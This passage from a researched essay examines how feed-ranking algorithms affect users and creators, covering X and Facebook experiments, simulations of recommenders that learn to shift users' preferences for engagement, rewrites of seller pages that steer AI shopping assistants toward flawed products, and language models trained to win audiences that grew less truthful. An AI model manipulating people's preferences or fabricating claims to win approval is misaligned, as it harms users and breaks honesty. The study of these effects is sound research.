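Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between switching the ranking on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. Participants who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. Participants who switched the ranking off kept following the accounts they already had. Someone who finds and follows an activist through the ranked feed will therefore still see that activist's posts after switching to a chronological feed.

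The researchers checked this by comparing the chronological feeds that people in each group saw, or would have seen if they had opened them. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, seven weeks with the ranked feed left them with 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feed, so the ranker had changed what they would see even without it.

The same may have happened on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 experiments, which would help explain why switching the ranking off there didn't change attitudes.

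The asymmetry is probably not due to chance. The group that switched the ranking off was three times as large as the group that switched it on, and its results were precise enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12 SD. The asymmetry could instead reflect differences between the groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than those who had stayed with the default, and more of them used X for hard news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but a trait like wanting control over one's feed could still affect both the choice of feed and the response to it. A more direct test would be to remove the newly followed accounts from some people's lists and see whether their opinions drifted back.

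Seven weeks of ranking left affective polarization unchanged, although other researchers have shifted it on X by reordering posts themselves.

### Clicks now and clicks later

These results could occur even if the ranker had no incentive to change anyone's politics. Posts in X's ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. If activists' posts get strong reactions, a ranker built to increase reactions will promote them, and the change in opinion may be a by-product.

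Whether a ranker has an incentive to change people depends largely on its horizon, which is how far ahead its training counts results. A short-horizon ranker learns to choose whatever will get the best response now. A long-horizon ranker learns, usually through reinforcement learning, to raise the total response over many later recommendations. If a video makes someone easier to please next week, training rewards only the long-horizon ranker for that effect.

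The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known version of the argument about incentives in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that an algorithm built to maximize clicks gets more of them by changing people's preferences than by satisfying them, because predictable people are easier to serve. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so in Russell's account the algorithm pushes users towards the extremes.

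The argument is sound for a capable ranker that optimizes over the long term, but doubtful as a description of the feeds of 2019. A ranker that learns only from the next click isn't rewarded for giving up that click to get more later. Changing someone's preferences is also slow and uncertain, and the gain could easily be too small to detect beside the much larger gains from matching people with things they already like. A person can also become more predictable without changing their preferences. Someone who discovers a channel about steam trains will probably click on its next video, but may have liked steam trains all along.

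Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a long-horizon ranker could learn the strategy Russell described, which they call user tampering. They compare the ranker with one trained in a world where recommendations do not affect people's later preferences. Under their definition, the original ranker is exploiting user tampering if the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation.

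In the simulation, a ranker recommends 30 articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Whenever the ranker shows an article from the opposing side, the user becomes more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

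Suppose each right-wing article multiplies this user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.1 (an invented figure). The ranker could show only left-wing articles, or it could begin with seven right-wing ones, which raise the chance from 40% to the 75% limit:

30 left-wing articles: 30 × 0.40 = 12 clicks

7 right-wing articles, then 23 left-wing: 7 × 0.10 + 23 × 0.75 ≈ 18 clicks

A short-horizon ranker would never begin this way, because a right-wing article is only a quarter as likely to get a click. The long-horizon ranker loses about two clicks at the start and gains eight later. But if each right-wing article raised the chance of a click by only 2%, no such plan would get more than 12 clicks. If the ranker made 10 recommendations instead of 30, the best plan would gain less than a tenth of a click. So the incentive depends on both the horizon and how easily people change.

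Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a standard reinforcement-learning program learned this kind of plan. It first checked left-wing users' leanings, then showed them mostly right-wing articles during the second quarter of the session, and mostly left-wing articles after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It recommended centrist articles to the centrist, whose preferences it couldn't shift.

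However, a crude rule that picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful one earned about as many clicks. So a designer might lose few clicks by choosing a safer ranker, although the program kept arriving at the manipulative one. The researchers built the polarizing effect into the simulation, citing studies in which contact with opposing views hardened people's own. The simulation shows that a ranker can find and use such an effect if it exists, but not that any real ranker has done so.

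### How far a short horizon protects users

An induced preference shift is a change in what people prefer that a recommender causes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated these shifts in users whose tastes moved towards whatever they expected to be able to enjoy. Simulated users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so a ranker could get more engagement by shifting users towards those tastes.

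The researchers measured engagement in the usual way, from users' tastes at the time. They then scored the same items by the tastes users had started with, and by the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations. These two scores fall when a ranker gets engagement by changing users' tastes in ways they wouldn't otherwise have changed.

| Simulated ranker | Engagement | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes after random recommendations |
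|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon ranker got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one by giving people things they did not originally want. The short-horizon ranker changed people in the same direction, but less. Limiting a ranker to immediate results removes an incentive to change people, but its rankings can still change them.

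The penalty worked well but reduced the long-horizon ranker's engagement by about 30%, which a company would certainly notice. A company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model on past choices to forecast how users would change under a new ranker. The model put the rankers in the right order but overestimated the manipulative one's score. When they trained that ranker on simulated users, its three scores added up to 3.36, while the model's estimate was 7.17. For the penalized ranker, the estimate was almost exactly right. The researchers deliberately chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and they note that not all real settings will.

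Training a ranker on short-term results can also fail to keep it from optimizing for long-term ones. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied programs that change their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender that drives away its least predictable readers will become more accurate without getting better at prediction. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the program behaves as though the incentive didn't exist, usually because the benefit never appears in its training.

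The researchers tested this with a simple game. In each round, a program can defect or cooperate. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A program that maximizes only its current score should always defect, and programs with ordinary short-horizon training nearly always did. They then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate scored higher, so they multiplied, and cooperation often spread through the population even though each copy still learned only from its immediate reward.

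In a simulated news service, the same selection among copies made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. This happened only once accuracy had passed about 60%, so the incentive didn't affect weaker recommenders. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the copies between separate groups of readers, so that no copy would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

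Platforms select rankers in a similar way when engineers test several versions and keep the one that brings people back. Even if every version learns only from immediate clicks, the one they keep could be one that happens to form habits. But engineers make far fewer such choices than there were in the simulation, and it is unclear whether they make enough to matter.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

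A possible remedy is to reward the ranker for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of the clicks the user makes. The ranker would then seem to gain nothing by changing the user. Researchers analyse such proposals with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what. In the diagram for an ordinary long-horizon recommender, a path of arrows runs from the recommendation to the user's opinions, then to later clicks, and then to the ranker's reward. An earlier analysis by Tom Everitt and colleagues found no such path through the user's changed opinions when the reward came from predicted clicks, and concluded that the design was safe in this respect.

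In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the diagram omits where the model comes from. Companies usually train such a model on past behaviour, which already includes the ways people changed after earlier recommendations. Suppose people who watch an angry political video go on to click on more videos. A model trained on their behaviour will predict extra clicks after an angry video, and a ranker that maximizes predicted clicks will choose it.

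Kenton and colleagues offer a test for whether a system influences something on purpose, which is whether it would have acted differently if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it isn't blocking the pipe on purpose. But if angry videos made people leave, the logs would record it, and a ranker trained on those logs would stop choosing those videos. By this test, the ranker influences people on purpose. The test has to include the training process, because a finished ranker with fixed settings doesn't adapt.

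The earlier conclusion may still hold if designers build a user model that leaves out the effects of recommendations. The original diagram looks the same whether or not they do, so it can't show whether a particular design is safe. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a practical difficulty with freezing a model of someone's tastes. If a user becomes interested in politics on their own, a ranker that relies on the old model will keep showing them little of it.

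### Knowing people's biases

What a ranker knows about its users also affects how it can raise its score. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. An AI that knows only their irrationalities can succeed only by exploiting them, whereas one that knows only their values has to offer people something they value to get what it wants.

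They illustrated this with a simulated recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos a day and scores a point if the user watches it to the end. Each video has features that match the user's preferences to some degree, such as its genre, and others that work on the user's weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The formulas are

chance of watching to the end = e^(−preference gap − weakness gap)

value to the user = 10 − 100 × preference gap

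where each gap is a squared distance between the video and the user. Zero value means that watching is no better or worse than doing something else.

For example, suppose a documentary has a preference gap of 0.05 and a weakness gap of 0.6. There is a 52% chance that the user will watch it to the end, and it is worth 5. The recommender instead picks a countdown of celebrity feuds with a preference gap of 0.15 and a weakness gap of 0.1, which has a 78% chance of being watched to the end but is worth −5.

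In the simulation, users finished 77% of the videos chosen by a recommender with full information about them, but the average value to them was −2.4. When a recommender always picked the video they would value most, they finished only 46%, but the average value was about +3. A recommender that started with information only about users' preferences did less harm than one that started with information only about their weaknesses, but both learned the rest from what people watched, and the average value moved towards −2.4 in both cases. So in this model, withholding information about people's weaknesses only delays the harm, and the eventual outcome depends on what the recommender is set to maximize. The model also assumes that users get no value from giving in to a weakness, which understates the value of cliffhangers.

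### Long-horizon rankers in use

Long-horizon ranking is no longer limited to simulations. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a YouTube system that takes predictions of short-term behaviour and chooses a set of videos to maximize long-term satisfaction. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest trained rankers on what people do after the first click.

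The largest reported gains come from short periods. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a live test on 40 million users of a video platform that compared a reinforcement-learning ranker with one that chose only for the next step. The reinforcement-learning ranker increased the number of videos people watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. Both rankers picked only from candidates that another part of the system had retrieved, so changing the selection method alone was enough to change behaviour noticeably. But the reinforcement-learning ranker looked ahead only to the end of a session, which gives it little time to change anyone's tastes.

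Gains over longer periods have been smaller. In a two-month trial on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, a ranker that estimated the long-term value of connecting each viewer with each author raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, according to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025). *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that training Pinterest's ranker to encourage return visits to saved posts raised clicks on those visits by about 1% in a two-month trial with about 12 million people in each group. The platforms and measures differ too much to compare closely, but neither result suggests that rankers greatly change their users. The trials also don't show whether rankers change tastes at all, since watch time and return visits would rise whether the ranker found better matches or made people easier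 to please.

An experiment on another short-video platform shows how hard these explanations are to separate. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign to reduce late-night viewing. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities urged people to go to bed, but only for randomly chosen users. Those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%. Their engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

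Luo and colleagues conclude that the ranker had shown some users too few celebrity videos to learn that those users liked them. The campaign supplied the missing evidence, and the ranker then recommended more of these videos. If they are right, the lasting change was in the ranker, whereas on X it was in which accounts people followed. The users' tastes may not have changed at all, though the clicks could look similar if the campaign had created a new taste.

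Evidence from TikTok gives little support to Russell's idea that feeds make people more predictable. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that users spend most of each day's viewing on a few topics, but that these topics change often and never settle. The researchers' model was only 70% accurate at predicting whether someone would watch more than a tenth of a video. TikTok has far more data and can probably do better. To test Russell's claim properly, a platform would have to check whether the same people become easier to predict over several years, after allowing for the extra data it has collected about them.

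## Whether ranking changes what people create

People who write posts also see which ones do well. Suppose a baker posts a photograph of a wedding cake and a complaint about a rude customer, and the complaint gets forty times the response. The baker may well post more complaints. The pool of posts available to the ranker would then contain more of what it promotes, even though the ranker wrote none of them.

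This kind of adaptation removes a limit on how far selection can go. With a fixed pool, the best of 1,000 posts scores only about 3.2 SD above average. Suppose instead that after each round every author imitates the top tenth, and the new posts vary as much as the old ones did. If scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth average about 1.75 SD above the pool's mean, so the mean rises by about that much each round. After four rounds, the average post scores 7 SD above the original mean, which only about one in 800 billion of the original posts would have reached. Dog breeders got from wolves to chihuahuas in a similar way, just by choosing which animals had puppies.

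Real authors imitate less closely, and many don't care how many people see their posts, so a real pool would change much more slowly. Even slow change weakens any safety guarantee that depends on the pool. A quantilizer's expected harm is at most a fixed multiple of the pool's average harm, and that average can rise as authors learn what the system picks.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new goal for the managers of the News Feed, the company's main feed. They were to help people interact with friends and family, instead of helping them find relevant content. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, uses internal documents to reconstruct what followed.

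Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. The documents show that the company was also motivated by a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017, and by staff fears that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

The company gave points to the interactions that a post produced and called the total "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

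| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. The ranker also favoured posts that it predicted would get comments and shares further down a chain of reshares, which staff called "downstream MSI". The weight on emoji reactions was slightly older. The ranker had counted each reaction as five likes since 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*.

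The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests that August. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But many users Facebook surveyed that summer said the quality of their feeds had dropped.

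Publishers noticed too. In the autumn, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. At the top rate of 30 points each, those 29,000 responses would have counted as much as 870,000 likes. BuzzFeed's articles about animals and self-care had trouble spreading, and Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

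Political parties gave similar accounts. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that it had increased its share of negative posts from half to 80%, explicitly because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents harshly, but that "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

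Most of this evidence is what publishers and political parties told Facebook about themselves. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so it had a reason to complain, and a party might blame an algorithm for attacks it would have made anyway. But admitting to having become nastier is unflattering, and parties in several countries told Facebook much the same thing.

Statistics on content are harder to interpret, because Facebook's announcement affected everyone and left no comparison group. One security firm found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in 15 months, but the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which alone could explain the rise. Catalan News' *UPF study finds increase in ideological polarization and biased or false news* describes an analysis of more than six million American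 news links shared on Facebook between 2017 and 2020. The links became more polarized, and the shifts coincided with changes to the weights in 2018 and 2020, but the researchers did not think they could establish that the changes directly caused the shifts.

### What Facebook changed back

A Facebook employee had asked whether counting each reaction as five likes would bring more controversial posts than agreeable ones, according to Nieman Lab (2021), which summarized the Post's reporting. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

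An early remedy was to halve the scores of posts the system classified as harmful. This worked for ordinary posts, but a few had scores as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to put them at the top of the feed.

Changing the weights worked better. When Facebook finally set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on the site didn't fall. In the spring of 2020, the company also reduced the weight on downstream MSI for civic and health information, after finding in tests that this slowed the spread of false content. Staff wanted to extend the change to other subjects. Zuckerberg was willing to test this, but according to an internal memo he would not launch it if it caused a material loss of MSI. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted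 comments and shares on political posts.

The angry emoji may have received too much blame. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that the fivefold weight applied to every reaction other than a like, and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The weight therefore probably lifted far more posts that people loved than posts that angered them. But an author who provoked anger still got five points for each angry reaction, and a significant comment was worth six times as much as any emoji.

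Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, used software to classify 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news outlets in six countries between January 2020 and April 2024. Only about 13% of the posts were negative, and these got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts. The number of shares didn't differ significantly. Frances Haugen, the former employee who disclosed the documents, told British lawmakers that "anger and hate is the easiest way to grow on Facebook" (Stars and Stripes, 2021), but that doesn't seem to have been true for news organizations in these years.

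These results weaken the idea that negativity always helps a post, but they don't contradict the parties' accounts. The data begin after the period the parties described, when Facebook was already adjusting its weights. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) also found that Facebook showed less news in later years, by comparing news outlets with pages that the changes should not have affected, such as those of shop chains and sports leagues. And negative posts aren't necessarily divisive. A report of a fatal flood gives readers little to argue about, while a list of things that white people say started thousands of arguments without containing any bad news.

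### Learning from likes

BuzzFeed and the Polish party employed people to study what spread. Ordinary users may adapt without planning to, because they repeat what gets a response.

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied this process in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, using 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were less political on the whole, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. The researchers trained software to recognize moral outrage and checked whether people expressed more of it the day after their outraged tweets had done well.

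People whose outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual expressed only 2–3% more outrage the next day. Someone who normally posted ten outraged tweets a day would post about a quarter of a tweet more, on average. The increase was smaller among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. These comparisons adjust for how much people tweet and how well their other tweets do, but they can't prove that the likes and shares caused the change.

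Two experiments with 120 people each come closer to proving that ranking changes what people create. In the first, participants scrolled through a simulated feed and then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. Their goal was to collect as many likes as possible, and the outraged tweets earned more. Among people who had seen a calm feed, the odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10% with each choice. People who had seen a mostly outraged feed already favoured outrage by about five to one at the start.

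In the second experiment, people who had seen a calm feed got more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to post those. This suggests that people can learn from likes to post calm content as well as outrage. But the participants chose between other people's tweets for points, which is easier than changing how they write.

A ranker influences this learning because it determines how many people see a post, and so how many can like it. An experiment that changes only what participants read would miss most of that influence. This may be one reason Brady's later experiment on Bluesky found no significant effect on what people posted. In the browser experiment, however, hiding toxic posts did make people's own posts less toxic.

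### A game between authors

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) uses game theory to work out where such adaptation ends up. In the model, creators can put effort into quality, such as checking facts, or use tricks, such as a sensational headline. Both raise engagement, but readers benefit only from quality and dislike the tricks.

The simplest version has two authors, identical readers and tricks that cost nothing:

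engagement = quality + tricks

value to the reader = 1 + quality − tricks

cost to the author = quality

The 1 means that even a post made with no effort is worth something to the reader. The game has four steps:

1. Each author chooses an amount of quality and of tricks without knowing what the other will choose.
2. A reader arrives.
3. The platform discards any post with a negative value to the reader and shows the remaining one with the most engagement.
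4. The reader reads it, and its author earns 1. Both authors pay their costs, whether or not the platform showed their post.

Since tricks take no effort, each author adds them until the post is worth exactly zero to the reader, because the platform would discard a post with any more. An author can then gain more engagement only by raising quality, which makes room for an equal amount of extra tricks.

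No fixed quality is stable, because if one author always chose 0.5, the other could choose 0.51 and win every time. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither author can gain by changing theirs alone. Here, each author picks a quality at random between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. An author who picks 0.8, for example, gives up 0.8 and wins 80% of the time. Every choice earns zero on average, so neither author can do better by changing.

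The next table compares this outcome with the outcomes under two other ranking rules, to which the authors also adapt. The figures are averages for the post the platform shows.

| Platform's rule | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Highest quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

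When posts are chosen at random, creators make no effort, yet readers do better than under engagement ranking because creators have no reason to use tricks. Immorlica and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of creators, as long as readers are identical and an effortless post has some value to them. If an effortless post has zero or negative value, readers get no value under either rule.

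Making tricks harder can lower the quality of what people create. The average quality of the winning post is 0.67 when tricks take no effort, but 0.14 when a unit of tricks takes half as much effort as a unit of quality, since effort that goes into tricks can't go into quality. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms publish their ranking formulas, as X has since done again, so that creators needn't waste effort on working them out. Readers in this example wouldn't benefit, because creators use the extra quality to support more tricks. The average value to readers is 0.08 when tricks take effort and zero when they don't.

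The model also predicts that better posts will contain more tricks, since a post needs quality to keep readers who dislike the tricks. Immorlica and colleagues tested this with Twitter data that Milli's team had collected, using likes to measure quality and the author's anger to measure tricks. Angrier tweets tended to have more likes, but the rank correlation was only 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality, because people like angry tweets that they agree with.

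The results depend on readers being alike. If some readers tolerate tricks much better than others, engagement ranking can serve readers better than random choice in some cases and worse in others. With enough different kinds of reader, engagement ranking can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because each author writes for one kind of reader, can win only a small part of the audience, and so invests little. A platform that tests its ranker on existing posts would never discover this, since engagement ranking by definition gets the most engagement from any fixed set of posts.

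The model makes engagement ranking look better than it is in one respect. It assumes that readers can tell what a post is worth before they read it and that the platform never shows them one they would regret reading, but clickbait works because both assumptions are false.

### Rewriting for an AI ranker

Many people now ask AI systems which product to buy or which source to trust, and the systems pick from pages that other people wrote. This gives authors a new ranker to adapt to. Generative engine optimization, the successor to search engine optimization, is the practice of rewriting pages so that these systems mention them more often.

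*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 rounds of ranking and rewriting. It used real documents from six domains (retail, video games, books, web, news and debate), with 20 queries in each domain and five to ten documents per query. In each round, an AI model that stayed fixed throughout ranked the documents for each query. A statistical program then compared the top tenth with the rest on 25 features, such as length, readability and number of citations, and picked the five that best predicted success. Another model rewrote about 29% of the losing documents, chosen at random, to match the winners on those five features, with instructions to keep the facts.

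Every five rounds, a model from a third company scored the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Its scores agreed moderately with human ratings (rank correlation 0.58). The researchers measured whether documents that resembled the winners were also better. The rank correlation between resemblance and quality fell in all six domains, by an average of 0.068. The smallest drop was 0.018, for books, and the largest was 0.107, for web pages.

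The documents' average quality hardly changed in several domains and rose in retail. But the winning features became less reliable signs of quality, as Goodhart's law would predict. For example, a comparison table is a useful sign of care when only the careful guides to buying a tent have one, but it becomes much less useful once every seller has added one.

Rewriting might weaken the link no matter which features it targets, so the researchers also ran the simulation in three of the domains with randomly chosen features as targets.

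| Domain | Change with the ranker's features | Change with random features |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

The comparison supports the researchers' explanation for retail and news. It is weaker evidence for debate, where the correlation in the random version started at only 0.009, so there was almost none to lose. The correlations were small everywhere. In the main simulation, the correlation for news started at only 0.164 and fell to 0.060, so the winning features were a poor guide to quality even before anyone had adapted to them.

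Models played the authors, the ranker and the judge, so the simulation can't show how fast human authors would adapt. It is probably milder than real competition in one way, because the rewriting model was instructed to be truthful. In an audit of 3,472 rewrites, only 3.4% contained invented claims.

Sellers have less reason to hold back from tailoring their pages to the ranking. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AI shopping assistants on 600 requests for products such as baby monitors and office chairs. For each test, they rewrote one page that a seller would control, to favour a product that matched the request poorly or failed one of its requirements. They left the product and all other pages unchanged. In the worst case, the rewriting raised by 83.2 percentage points the share of tests in which the flawed product reached the assistant's top three.

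That figure is the maximum over many kinds of rewriting, so most did less damage. Requiring the assistant to check important claims against the other pages before ranking anything reduced the effect by up to 39.2 points, but didn't eliminate it. An assistant that recommends products from a shortlist is very close to a system that only selects, and in these tests a single author with a stake in the result could often determine its choice.

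### Authors that are AI models

A rule that forbids a ranker to write posts doesn't stop another AI from tailoring posts to what it ranks highly. Language models already write some of the posts on X, and they can adapt to the ranking much faster than a party's press office can, because they can produce many versions of a post and learn from all the results.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They wrote two versions of each text, and another language model played 20 people with different personalities, who chose the version they preferred. One method trained the writing model on the winning versions, so the audience influenced it only by choosing between texts. A second method also trained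 it to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

The models became somewhat more persuasive and less honest. The largest change was in the social media posts of Qwen, one of the two models. After training by the second method, its posts beat those of the untrained version 57.5% of the time, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 to about 49 posts across 1,024 news stories. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78. A sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

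Harmful content increased in 18 of El and Zou's 20 comparisons, though usually by much less. Misleading claims in sales pitches by Llama, the other model, rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The two exceptions were both in Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 6.6% with one method and 5.5% with the other. Competition for an audience therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful, though Llama had started with far more false posts than Qwen.

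Simulated people may be easier to fool than real ones. El and Zou tested this with human participants only for Llama's sales pitches. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This confirms that training made the pitches more persuasive to people, but not that false claims were the reason. Nearly all the pitches were accurate both before and after training, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier wording.

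## The case that the target matters more than the act of selecting

In Brady's laboratory experiments, people learned to post outrage when outrage earned more likes, and calm tweets when those earned more. A ranker's effects may likewise depend on its target. If so, the record of engagement feeds is mainly evidence against engagement as a target, and much weaker evidence against selection itself. To test this, researchers have to keep the pool of posts the same and change only the ranker's target.

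### Five rankings of the same posts

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026) came close to such a test in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*. They asked 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, to upvote, downvote or ignore 72 short posts on six topics, such as religion and the regulation of social media. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on these topics before and after reading feeds of three posts.

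The researchers filled the feeds in five ways. One feed was random, and another favoured posts with the most reactions of any kind. A personalized feed favoured posts that the reader's own political side had approved of, while a bridging feed favoured posts that both sides had approved of. An "intelligence" feed favoured posts likely to make the group's beliefs more accurate.

The personalized engagement feed produced the most polarized and least accurate beliefs of the five feeds, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. Yet readers rated its posts as more insightful. The intelligence feed improved accuracy compared with random and engagement ranking, and the bridging feed sometimes increased agreement between liberals and conservatives.

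The experiment's feed had only three posts. People restated their beliefs right after reading them, so the experiment can't show how long the changes last. A designer also still has to choose between ranking for agreement across political sides and ranking for accuracy, since two sides can agree on something false. A ranker can aim at accuracy only where someone can eventually check the answer, which is possible for a forecast of next year's unemployment but not for whether religion does more good than harm.

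### Hostile posts moved down and up

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; later version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested one ranking target in both directions, showing people more or fewer hostile political posts in their own X feeds. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model. The model scored each political post from 0 to 8 by counting how many of eight attitudes it expressed, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that scored at least 4 counted as hostile. A complaint about one bipartisan budget deal might score only 1, so the extension would not move it.

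The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants, who saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. The table shows the effects on scales of 0 to 100.

| Rating | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts moved up |
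|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be nearly zero or twice the estimate. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. But about three quarters of participants hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

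The near symmetry is good evidence that the target matters. In both experiments, people wrote every post and a language model picked which ones to move. Reversing the direction was enough to reverse the effect. The experiments weren't exact opposites, though, because the second added posts to people's feeds while the first only reordered them.

### Six months with other rankers

A week is too short to show whether such effects last. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers chose three from a competition between research teams and added two of their own. A browser extension sent the first few dozen posts of each feed to a server, which could reorder them and, for some rankers, add or remove posts. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one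 of the rankers or to a control group, whose posts also went through the server but came back unchanged.

| Ranker | What it did | Effect on affective polarization (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 |
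| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added stories from 95 credible news outlets with varied political leanings | −0.044 |
| All five combined | | −0.027 |

All five estimates showed a fall in polarization, but they were too imprecise to show which ranker worked best. The combined effect is tiny for any one person. Someone in the middle of the group would move to about the 49th percentile of polarization. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth.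 Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which is a less obvious improvement than feeling warmer towards the other.

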